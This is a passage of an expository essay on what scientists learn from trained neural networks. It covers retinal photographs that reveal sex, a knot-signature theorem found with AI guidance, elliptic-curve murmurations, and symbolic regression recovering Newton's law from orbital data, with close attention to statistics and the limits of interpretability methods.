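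Even a correct account of the look-ahead would not be enough to predict the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read off the move each layer would choose. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves.

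The cause seems to be a preference for safe play in the last layers. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more after the same change but failed 129 it had solved before. The caution presumably helps in most games, where a sacrifice is usually a mistake.

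Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Unlike the bishop move to g5, a mate in two has a short proof, because a program can try every reply. People can therefore write a partial specification that requires the network to play a move that forces mate in two whenever one exists. They can test this without understanding the network, and a forgotten mate in two is a counterexample. The complete engine finds these moves given enough search time, although the network's last layer makes it take longer.

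## Reading sex from retinal photographs

No rule defines what a man's retina looks like in the way that the rules of chess define a forced mate. A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from it. It also shows the macula, a darker area whose centre, the fovea, provides the sharpest vision. Eye doctors search these photographs for signs of disease, but they did not know that the photographs could also reveal the patient's sex.

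### A prediction that nobody could explain

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate risk factors for heart disease, including age, sex, blood pressure and smoking. The researchers could check each prediction of sex against the patient's record, even though nobody knew how to tell sex from a retinal photograph. For sex, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and on 999 patients from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

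The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three men score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two women score 0.6 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But if the network answers "male" whenever the score is above 0.5, it is right about only three of the five people, an accuracy of 0.6. Several papers on this subject nevertheless treat AUC and accuracy as the same measure.

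Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), a group of doctors, repeated the result without writing any code. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, they gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically. Their network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on later photographs from the same study. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with foveal disease, which were rare in the training data and accounted for most of the drop. *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) reports 84% accuracy for standard networks trained on photographs from a German health study.

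Korot and colleagues checked the network's answers against each patient's recorded sex, which can be wrong. For one test image, the recorded sex did not match a genetic test. The network's answer agreed with the genetic test, so it counted as a mistake.

As with pedestrian recognisers, researchers can test these networks but cannot prove that they are right about every photograph. They could still write partial specifications, such as that a network must give the same answer for a patient's left and right eyes.

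### Where a network looks and what it uses

A *heat map* colours the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter responding to another paper, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) made heat maps by covering each part of a photograph in turn with a grey square. They ran their own network again each time and recorded how much its score changed. The area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula did so in about half.

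Such a map shows where the useful information is, but not what it is. One network might label an image "male" when the ring around the disc is dark, and another might do so when the vessels leave the disc at a wide angle. Both would depend on the same small area, so their heat maps could look alike. Covering that area hides its colour, shape and vessels at once.

The map showed Dieck and colleagues where to look, but they had to find out for themselves what differed there. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores, and noticed a difference in the angles between the vessels.

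Another limitation of Poplin and colleagues' heat maps is that they came from separate, smaller networks trained only to make maps, so the networks that scored 0.97 may have used different features. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. For sex, they agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, the vessels in 71% and nothing specific in 50%.

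Another technique alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, so that people can compare the two versions and see what changed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that when a second trained model draws the altered version, it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier, what the second model learned about normal images, or a side effect of the search.

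### Four phases, from pictures to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) accept that such pictures are unreliable and use them only as a source of ideas. Their method has four phases.

1. *Train a network.* They fine-tuned a standard image network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes, after mirroring every right eye so that it looked like a left one. On two sets of new photographs, its AUC was 0.66 and 0.73. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.
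2. *Form hypotheses.* Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. The team also had a program alter photographs to make the network's "male" or "female" output as strong as possible. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. From these impressions the researchers wrote down 14 measurable differences, such as "the total length of the vessel branches is greater in men".
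3. *Explore.* They measured all 14 in 100 photographs that the network had never seen, and nine showed a significant difference in the predicted direction.
4. *Verify.* They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. Five held.

The table gives each difference as d, the gap between the men's and women's averages divided by the typical spread among people of the same sex. In the last phase, for example, men's retinas averaged 349 vessel junctions and women's averaged 333, with a spread of about 56, so d is 0.30.

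| Measurement | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | More in men |
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | More in men |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Darker in men |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Greater in men |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Greater in men |
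| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Area covered by vessels, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every difference shrank in the larger set, and some almost vanished. With 100 photographs, a difference needs a d of about 0.33 to count as significant, so those that pass tend to be exaggerated by chance. Without the last phase, the paper would have reported four differences that probably do not exist or are too small to matter. Some real differences may also have been missed because the first set was small. Vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the nose side had a d of 0.28 and was dropped, although four of the five verified differences are smaller.

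Two of the five differences, in vessel length and upper-quarter coverage, are fragile. Their corrected p-values were 0.045 and 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. In the published results, a tenth difference, in the macula's vessels, passed the exploration phase but is missing from the retest. If it had been retested and failed, correcting for that extra test would have pushed both p-values above 0.05. The 500 photographs in the last two phases also appear to come from only 367 patients, but the statistical test treats every eye as independent.

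Because the last two phases tested eyes and not the network, they provide evidence that men's retinas have slightly more vessel junctions, but not that the network counts them. To test whether it does, someone could add or remove small branches in a photograph and see whether the network's score changes. Jenner and colleagues did something similar when they altered the information for one chess square at a time.

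### Teaching the features to ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could use the new features. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists chose correctly in 51.6% of pairs and the non-experts in 52.0%, no better than chance. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and the participants practised on 50 pairs with feedback after each one. Afterwards the ophthalmologists got 65.9% right and the non-experts 66.2%.

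The paper reports the ophthalmologists' improvement as d = 2.63, which looks very large next to the values in the table. Here d is the gain of 14 percentage points divided by the spread between participants, which was only about 5 points. The value is large because the participants' scores were close together. They did not become good at the task, and still chose the wrong eye in a third of the pairs.

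Years of experience with retinal images gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to require long practice. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners did as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than using it.

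However, the training combined descriptions of the features with 50 corrected examples, and no group received the examples alone. As in the study of grandmasters, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extracted knowledge. The participants may have learned other differences from the examples, including ones nobody has named.

AUC is the probability of correctly choosing the man's eye from a pair, so 66% correct corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, close to the network's scores. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network had learned. But two judges who each get 66 of 100 pairs right could disagree on as many as 68 of them, so comparing people's answers with the network's pair by pair would be better evidence.

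### How much the five features explain

The researchers did not build a classifier from the five features alone, but the table allows a rough estimate. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For vessel junctions, a d of 0.30 gives an AUC of 0.58. If the five features were independent of one another, their combined d would be

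√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55,

which gives an AUC of 0.65. They are not independent, since a retina with more junctions will also have more branches and usually a greater total length. Using only junctions and brightness gives 0.61.

The five features could therefore account for much of what Delavari and colleagues' network achieved, at least on the photographs where it scored 0.66, but they account for little of what the best networks do. An AUC of 0.97 requires a d of about 2.7, which is nine times the difference in vessel junctions. The features would rank 35 to 39 of every 100 pairs wrongly, while Poplin and colleagues' networks, which learned from about 540 times as many images, would rank three wrongly. A stronger network might have suggested other hypotheses.

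In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, the paper that Dieck and colleagues answered, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) measured properties that eye doctors already knew instead of trying to trace what a network does. These properties, measured in 112 healthy young volunteers, included vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colours around it. A formula that predicted sex from seven of the measurements had an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas were greener and bluer than men's, and their main upper artery ran closer to the macula. Men's retinas looked redder, probably because a thinner layer behind the retina lets the large vessels there show through.

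Some of this agrees with Delavari and colleagues' results. The men in the Japanese study had lower green and blue values around the disc, so that area would also look darker in black-and-white versions of their photographs. But the Japanese study compared about 40 measurements in one group of people without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its other differences may be due to chance.

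A reader can check a seven-term formula by hand, and this one seems to contain a misprint. A score above 0 should mean "male", but the women's average measurements give a score of about 11.6, so the constant of −1.27 is probably wrong. Reading the 22 million weights in one of Poplin and colleagues' networks would not reveal a similar error.

*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.80 for people over 40, using a larger formula with 42 measurements. The results so far come from different populations, so small differences between them mean little.

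| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five verified features, estimated | 0.61–0.65 |
| People trained on the features, choosing from pairs | 0.66 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Seven measurements in a formula | 0.78 |
| 42 measurements in a formula | 0.80 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 0.93 |
| Poplin and colleagues' networks | 0.97 |

### What the formulas miss

Dieck and colleagues also concluded that vessel angles differ between the sexes, but found that learning about the angles did not help people much. In an online quiz, 210 participants read a tutorial on the angles, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then judged 50 more. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 82.9% for the team's network. Single photographs are harder to judge than pairs, but under the bell-curve assumption 54% on single photographs corresponds to only about 56%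 on pairs, well below the 66% in Delavari and colleagues' study.

The network did not need the colours that Yamashita and colleagues' formula relies on. Dieck and colleagues had adjusted the photographs to increase contrast, which removed most of the colour difference between men and women. They found little overlap between predictions for adjusted and unadjusted photographs. Networks trained on differently prepared photographs can rely on different signs, so there may be no single answer to what "the network" uses.

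One of their experiments tested the network itself instead of measuring eyes. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random. The team wondered whether this leaves a patchwork in the retina's light-sensitive cells that the network could detect. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they have no such patchwork. If the network depended on the patchwork, it should have failed to classify them as female, but it classified 33 of 36 as female, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

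Some of the missing information may concern depth, which a photograph captures poorly. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas throughout the macula, even after adjusting for the length of the eye. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, one network had an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. Thickness might slightly affect a photograph's colour or brightness, but nobody has shown that the networks use such effects. Dieck and colleagues thought that the remaining features might be "unknown or even unconceivable to us". If so, reading sex from photographs would be a Type 2 problem in Marr's sense, but the missing information could equally consist of many small differences that nobody has measured yet.

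### From sex differences to disease

Researchers chose this task because almost every medical dataset records sex, although doctors have no need to guess it from a photograph. They hope to use the same approach to find signs of disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues applied the first two phases to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's vessels. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, which made it harder for the network to use those differences to predict sex.

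The networks had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Their heat maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the advanced form in which new vessels grow. They present this as a hypothesis and say that the maps do not show which feature or type of damage the networks used. For instance, the networks might have detected the ordinary sex difference in the macula instead of an effect of diabetes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring the damage directly, or following patients to see which complications they develop.

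Yamashita and colleagues' 2026 study shows how a signal like this, here an apparent link between smoking and the look of the retina, can turn out to be an artefact. They used their 42 measurements to score each retina from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine), and compared the scores with health records from 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57. This difference was highly significant, but it arose because most of the smokers were men (69.5% of the men smoked, and only 15.1% of the women). Smokers and non-smokers of the same sex did not differ significantly, averaging 0.34 and 0.36 among men and 0.65 and 0.64 among women.

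A network could produce the same artefact without anyone noticing. On Kumejima, a person's sex alone predicts smoking with an AUC of 0.78. A network trained there to detect smokers could score well by recognising men, and its heat maps would still highlight the vessels and optic disc. Poplin and colleagues' networks predicted smoking with an AUC of 0.71, and the paper does not separate any effect of smoking from what the networks could infer from age and sex.

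Comparing men with men and women with women removes this artefact, but chance findings are more likely in small subgroups. On Kumejima, women with high blood pressure had more feminine retinas than other women, with average scores of 0.68 and 0.63. So did women with diabetes, though there were only 27 of them. When Yamashita and colleagues analysed sex, age, smoking and both conditions together, only sex was significantly related to the score.

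## Turning learned predictions into theorems and physical laws

Mathematicians can prove statements about every knot, which nobody can do for retinas. A pattern that a network finds in knots can therefore become a theorem, even if the network is often wrong.

### From a prediction to a theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using *invariants*, quantities that don't change when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it.

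One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. To compute it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot and record in a square table how loops drawn on the surface wind around each other. The signature is the number of the table's positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. It limits how simple a surface bounded by the knot can be in four dimensions.

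Other invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a hyperbolic geometry, in which lines that start out parallel spread apart. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so measurements of the space, such as its volume, are invariants. Close to the knot, the geometry determines a tube whose surface can be cut open and laid flat as a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, goes once around it. Mathematicians write λ as a positive number and μ as a complex number that gives its length and direction.

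According to DeepMind (2021), existing theory had not suggested that the signature was related to this geometry. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, against a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. Signatures are always even, so every wrong prediction was the next possible value above or below the correct one.

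The researchers then calculated how strongly a small change in each measurement affected the network's error. The ones that mattered most were λ and the two parts of μ, and a second network that received only these three numbers did as well as the first. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope = real part of λ/μ = λ × Re(μ) ÷ |μ|².

The slope is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from 0 as the parallelogram leans. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

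| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

A linear formula that used only the slope predicted the signature as accurately as the original network. The team conjectured that the slope and twice the signature σ never differ by much more than the volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂.

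This is false, although several large datasets supported it. Suppose q full twists are added to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction. Davies and colleagues prove that, for large q, the slope is −9q and twice the signature is −8q, each to within a fixed amount. The gap therefore grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so enough twists will break the inequality whatever the constants are. Randomly generated knots seldom have so many twists in one place, and the data showed no sign that the inequality was false.

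Heavily twisted knots have a very short closed path in the space around them. The *injectivity radius*, roughly half the length of the shortest such path, detects this, and adding it gives a statement that the team could prove:

there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot, |2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³.

The theorem does not give a value for c. The most extreme knots the team found require c to be at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough.

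The proof divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra and uses them to build a surface that spans the knot and whose edge follows the slope as closely as possible. The number of tetrahedra is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature in terms of any spanning surface, and if the surface has few pieces, the signature must be close to the value predicted from the slope. No step uses the network's weights or accuracy, so the theorem would still hold if the network had been wrong about most knots. The theorem also does not verify the network, whose 78% accuracy was measured on one distribution of knots.

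Mathematicians could already compute signatures exactly, so the task the network learned was fully specified, but they did not know that two known quantities were related. TechTalks' *DeepMind's AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) reported that some mathematicians and computer scientists called the paper's findings breakthroughs, while others were more sceptical about the use of deep learning. The sceptics have a point, since a linear formula with one variable does as well as the network. However, the team defined that variable only after they had used the network to find which measurements to combine.

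Davies and colleagues also applied the method to Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which arise in the study of symmetry. A conjecture then 40 years old says that each polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph without knowing the labels on its edges. A network learned to predict the polynomials fairly well, and the parts of the graph it relied on led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two. They proved that one such split, defined using the labels, gives the polynomial. If every such split works, the old conjecture is true. They checked by computer that every such split works for about three million graphs, but the slope conjecture had also passed tests on large datasets before it proved false.

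### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime number p, number theorists count the pairs (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. They define aₚ as p minus that count. For this curve and p = 5, one such pair is (2, 1), because 1² = 1 and 2³ − 2 = 6 both leave remainder 1. There are seven pairs in total, so a₅ = 5 − 7 = −2.

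The curve's rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has, and it can be very hard to compute. Researchers trained machine-learning models to predict the rank from a list of aₚ values, which they did surprisingly well. He, Lee and colleagues investigated this success and report in *Murmurations* (2026) that the average of aₚ over many curves, plotted against p, rises and falls in waves. They named the waves murmurations, after the movements of flocks of starlings. The pattern also appears in standard tools for interpreting learned models, such as plots of how strongly a prediction depends on each aₚ.

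Whether a wave starts upwards or downwards seems to depend only on whether the rank is even or odd. The waves also scale with the conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, so among curves with conductors twice as large, the same wave appears at primes twice as large.

Mathematicians have proved that murmurations exist for several related families of objects. Nina Zubrilina did so for a class of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions (Martin, *Variations on murmurations*, 2025). *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that these cases came first because formulas already existed for averaging over all such functions at once, but not for averaging over elliptic curves alone. For elliptic curves, Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) derives a form of the pattern, but only by assuming other unproved conjectures.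 *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (November 2026) stated that nobody had yet proved an explicit formula for the waves in the elliptic curves where they first appeared.

People did much of the work in both discoveries, since they chose the data, noticed the pattern and put it into words. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a half-joking "Birch Test", in which an AI system must make a discovery without human intervention, and the discovery must be one that people can interpret and important enough to occupy serious mathematicians. On the need for interpretation, it comments that "an oracle is not mathematics". It credits murmurations with being important enough, but says that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed the whole test.

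### Choosing between accurate and short formulas

Physicists usually want a formula, and *symbolic regression* searches for one automatically. A program combines variables, constants and operations into candidate formulas, fits the constants to the data and compares the results. A longer formula can nearly always fit the data better, even if only by fitting the noise, so the program has to weigh accuracy against length.

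Suppose someone measures a force at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 8.1, 1.9, 0.93 and 0.48. The table shows four candidate formulas, each with its best-fitting constants. Length counts every variable, constant and operation, so c ÷ (r × r) has length 5. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the error falls from the previous row, divided by the number of added symbols.

| Formula | Length | Average squared error | Score |
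|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 9.4 | |
| c ÷ r | 3 | 1.8 | 0.83 |
| c ÷ (r × r) | 5 | 0.0041 | 3.04 |
| c ÷ (r × r) + d | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.11 |

The last formula is the most accurate, but its two extra symbols barely reduce the error. The inverse-square law has by far the highest score. A different scoring rule could favor a different formula, and no rule can select a formula that the program cannot write. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) notes that some methods only fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, so they cannot find a law that needs a term outside the list. Others build formulas freely, or first use a neural network to look for symmetries that divide the problem into simpler ones. MIPS, the program that converted small networks into Python, ran a similar search over short formulas.

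### Newton's law from 30 years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used this technique on NASA's record of the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They kept the last three years for validation.

They first trained a *graph network*, which treats each body as a point and each of the 465 pairs as a link between two points. For each link, a neural network takes the distance and direction between the bodies, together with one adjustable number per body, and outputs an arrow. The rest of the calculation is fixed:

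1. The arrow on one body is equal and opposite to the arrow on the other.
2. The model adds up all the arrows that act on a body.
3. It divides the sum by the body's adjustable number to get the acceleration.

These are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the arrows must act as forces and the adjustable numbers as masses. The researchers did not supply the masses or say how force depends on distance. The trained model predicted accelerations with a relative error of about 0.2%, and the masses it learned were off by 9.1% on average.

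The researchers then took the small network that computes the arrows, recorded its output for 500 cases and ran symbolic regression on them, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the highest score was

force = −G × M₁ × M₂ × **r** ÷ r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves an arrow of length 1/r², so this is Newton's inverse-square law.

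The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. Its simulated orbits stayed closer to the real ones than the network's, which drifted after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell to 1.6%. Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers became weaker as their explanations left out more of the network, but the details this formula left out were mostly errors.

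The masses of bodies that barely affect others remained uncertain. A planet's own mass cancels out of the calculation of its acceleration, so its orbit around the Sun reveals almost nothing about its mass. Measuring the mass requires observing the planet's pull on something else, and Mercury and Venus have no moons to observe.

The data can support the law but cannot prove it for all bodies at all times. Newton's formula is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, which general relativity predicts better. A knot theorem has no such exceptions, because people define what a knot is instead of measuring it.

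### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also predict orbits well without yielding any law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had the transformer predict the next position as a language model predicts the next word. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

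To find out whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it new tasks instead of examining its weights. They reasoned that someone who understands gravity can learn a related quantity from very few examples. They built 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of a system's masses, positions and velocities, trained a copy of the transformer a little further on each, and looked at how the copies generalised. If the transformer relied on those quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for systems with similar values. They often gave different answers for such systems, and sometimes gave similar answers for systems with very different values.

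The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the force of gravity. For the real solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the others poorly. They then used thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on the predicted forces in five random samples. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

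The search method did not cause the failure, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when Vafa and colleagues repeated it with a simple predictor. This predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar known cases. The comparison favours the simple predictor, because the transformer saw only positions, which hardly depend on a planet's mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move, and again got a meaningless formula.

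Three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly when asked to infer 450 force values from an orbit and ten examples, but nothing in the prompt identified the numbers as forces.

Predicting a planet's position may not require knowing the forces on it. A single planet moves around its star in an ellipse, as Kepler found decades before Newton explained why, and Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other. A network could therefore predict perfectly by working out the ellipse and continuing it. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned only to predict the next moves and trained them to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

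### Three replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the bins. The transformer starts with unrelated random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The published transformer had only partly learned this, and its internal map turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. A network cannot compute a force that depends on distance without representing how far apart two things are.

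They instead trained transformers on exact coordinates and added noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, the probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force but recovered the ellipse less well.

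Two positions are enough because of Newton's second law. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that receives only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration. This makes the probe's success less surprising, since the force is nearly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output position. The transformers given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so someone choosing a network by its predictions would have chosen one that fits Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues point out that their probes require people to know what to look for and that no network produced a written law.

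Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test destroyed what it was supposed to measure, because further training changes a network's weights. When they repeated the orbit experiment, further training made the deeper layers discard speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. When they instead left the weights unchanged and used linear probes, they recovered the inverse-square relation. In a supernova simulation, further training produced the opposite error, giving high accuracy for networks that had failed to learn the original prediction task.

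The two replies are hard to reconcile, because one finds too little information about distance in the transformer and the other finds the force itself. Both mainly concern what the network contains, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what it does with new tasks. A network can contain information it never uses, as the probes of AlphaZero showed. That information may be enough for someone who wants to extract a law, but the network's behaviour matters more to someone who wants to rely on it in new situations.

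A third group, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), tried to improve the predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, they kept the bins but also trained the transformer to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, even though it did not use these outputs when forecasting. On videos of a pendulum, replacing the usual forecasting step with learned equations of motion reduced the angle error over 400 steps from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But they warn that estimating a physical quantity better does not automatically improve long-term forecasts.

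### Why one network yielded the law

The experiments by Lemos and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues differ in much more than the type of network.

| | Graph network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Distance and direction between each pair of bodies | A long list of binned positions |
| Learns to predict | Accelerations | The next position |
| Has built in | Newton's second and third laws | Nothing about forces |
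| Source of the formula | The part that computes forces | Force predictions after further training |
| Result | Newton's law of gravity | A different meaningless formula for each sample |

The researchers knew in advance which part of the graph network would contain the force and which variables the force could depend on. They only had to find one short formula, and gravity has one. Lemos and colleagues say they could not have recovered the law without these assumptions, and that using logarithms of distances also helped. If the force had been what Marr called a Type 2 problem, with no description simpler than the process itself, the search would have returned either a very long formula or an inaccurate one.

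The available observations also limit what any method can recover. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) tests AI agents on an invented universe whose law of motion exists only in the researchers' code, so no agent can remember it from a textbook. The bodies carry charges that affect motion only through their product. Charges of 1 and 6 therefore produce the same motion as charges of 2 and 3, and no analysis of those orbits can tell the two pairs apart, although the agents can do so with a different set of observations.

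### Forces that break Newton's third law

The test on gravity had a known answer, but theory describes the forces in a dusty plasma only approximately. In such a plasma, grains of dust float in a gas of charged particles and repel or attract one another. Ions flow past the grains and gather behind them, so one grain can push another without an equal push in return. The forces between the grains alone therefore don't obey Newton's third law, although the grains and the gas together do. A model with the third law built in, like the one for the solar system, would get these forces wrong.

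*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023; journal version 2025) trained a model on the paths of grains filmed in three dimensions. The model, which allows unequal forces and grains of different sizes, accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the grains' accelerations. The learned forces showed that the grains' electric charge and the distance over which the forces fade do not follow the rules physicists had commonly assumed.

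Nobody had the right answer to compare with, so the researchers checked the model by using it to work out the grains' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. This is good evidence that the forces are real, at least in the conditions of that laboratory. The result is more a new measurement of how the forces behave than a universal formula like Newton's. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026) links such unequal forces to the repeated melting of small clusters of charged particles.

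### The missing failures

These successes do not show how often such attempts work, because teams that train a network and find no pattern seldom publish the result. Davies and colleagues describe two areas of mathematics where their method worked, but do not say how many others they tried. They expect the method to help only where people can generate large amounts of data and the pattern is visible in examples small enough to compute.

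Knowing the answer in advance can also hide failures. Lemos and colleagues restarted any training run whose error stayed too high, which is reasonable because the rule doesn't depend on the formula. But they also chose the coordinates, the operations and the built-in laws, and anyone who makes such choices for a famous problem knows which ones suit the answer. Researchers looking for an unknown law would not have that help, and might stop at a formula that merely fits well.

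The MIPS success rate came from tasks with known solutions. A fairer estimate would need a list of problems fixed before anyone tried them, including some with no known law, and a report of every result. The invented universe in *LLM-IDEA* removes the advantage of having seen the answer, but its designers still know that a law exists.

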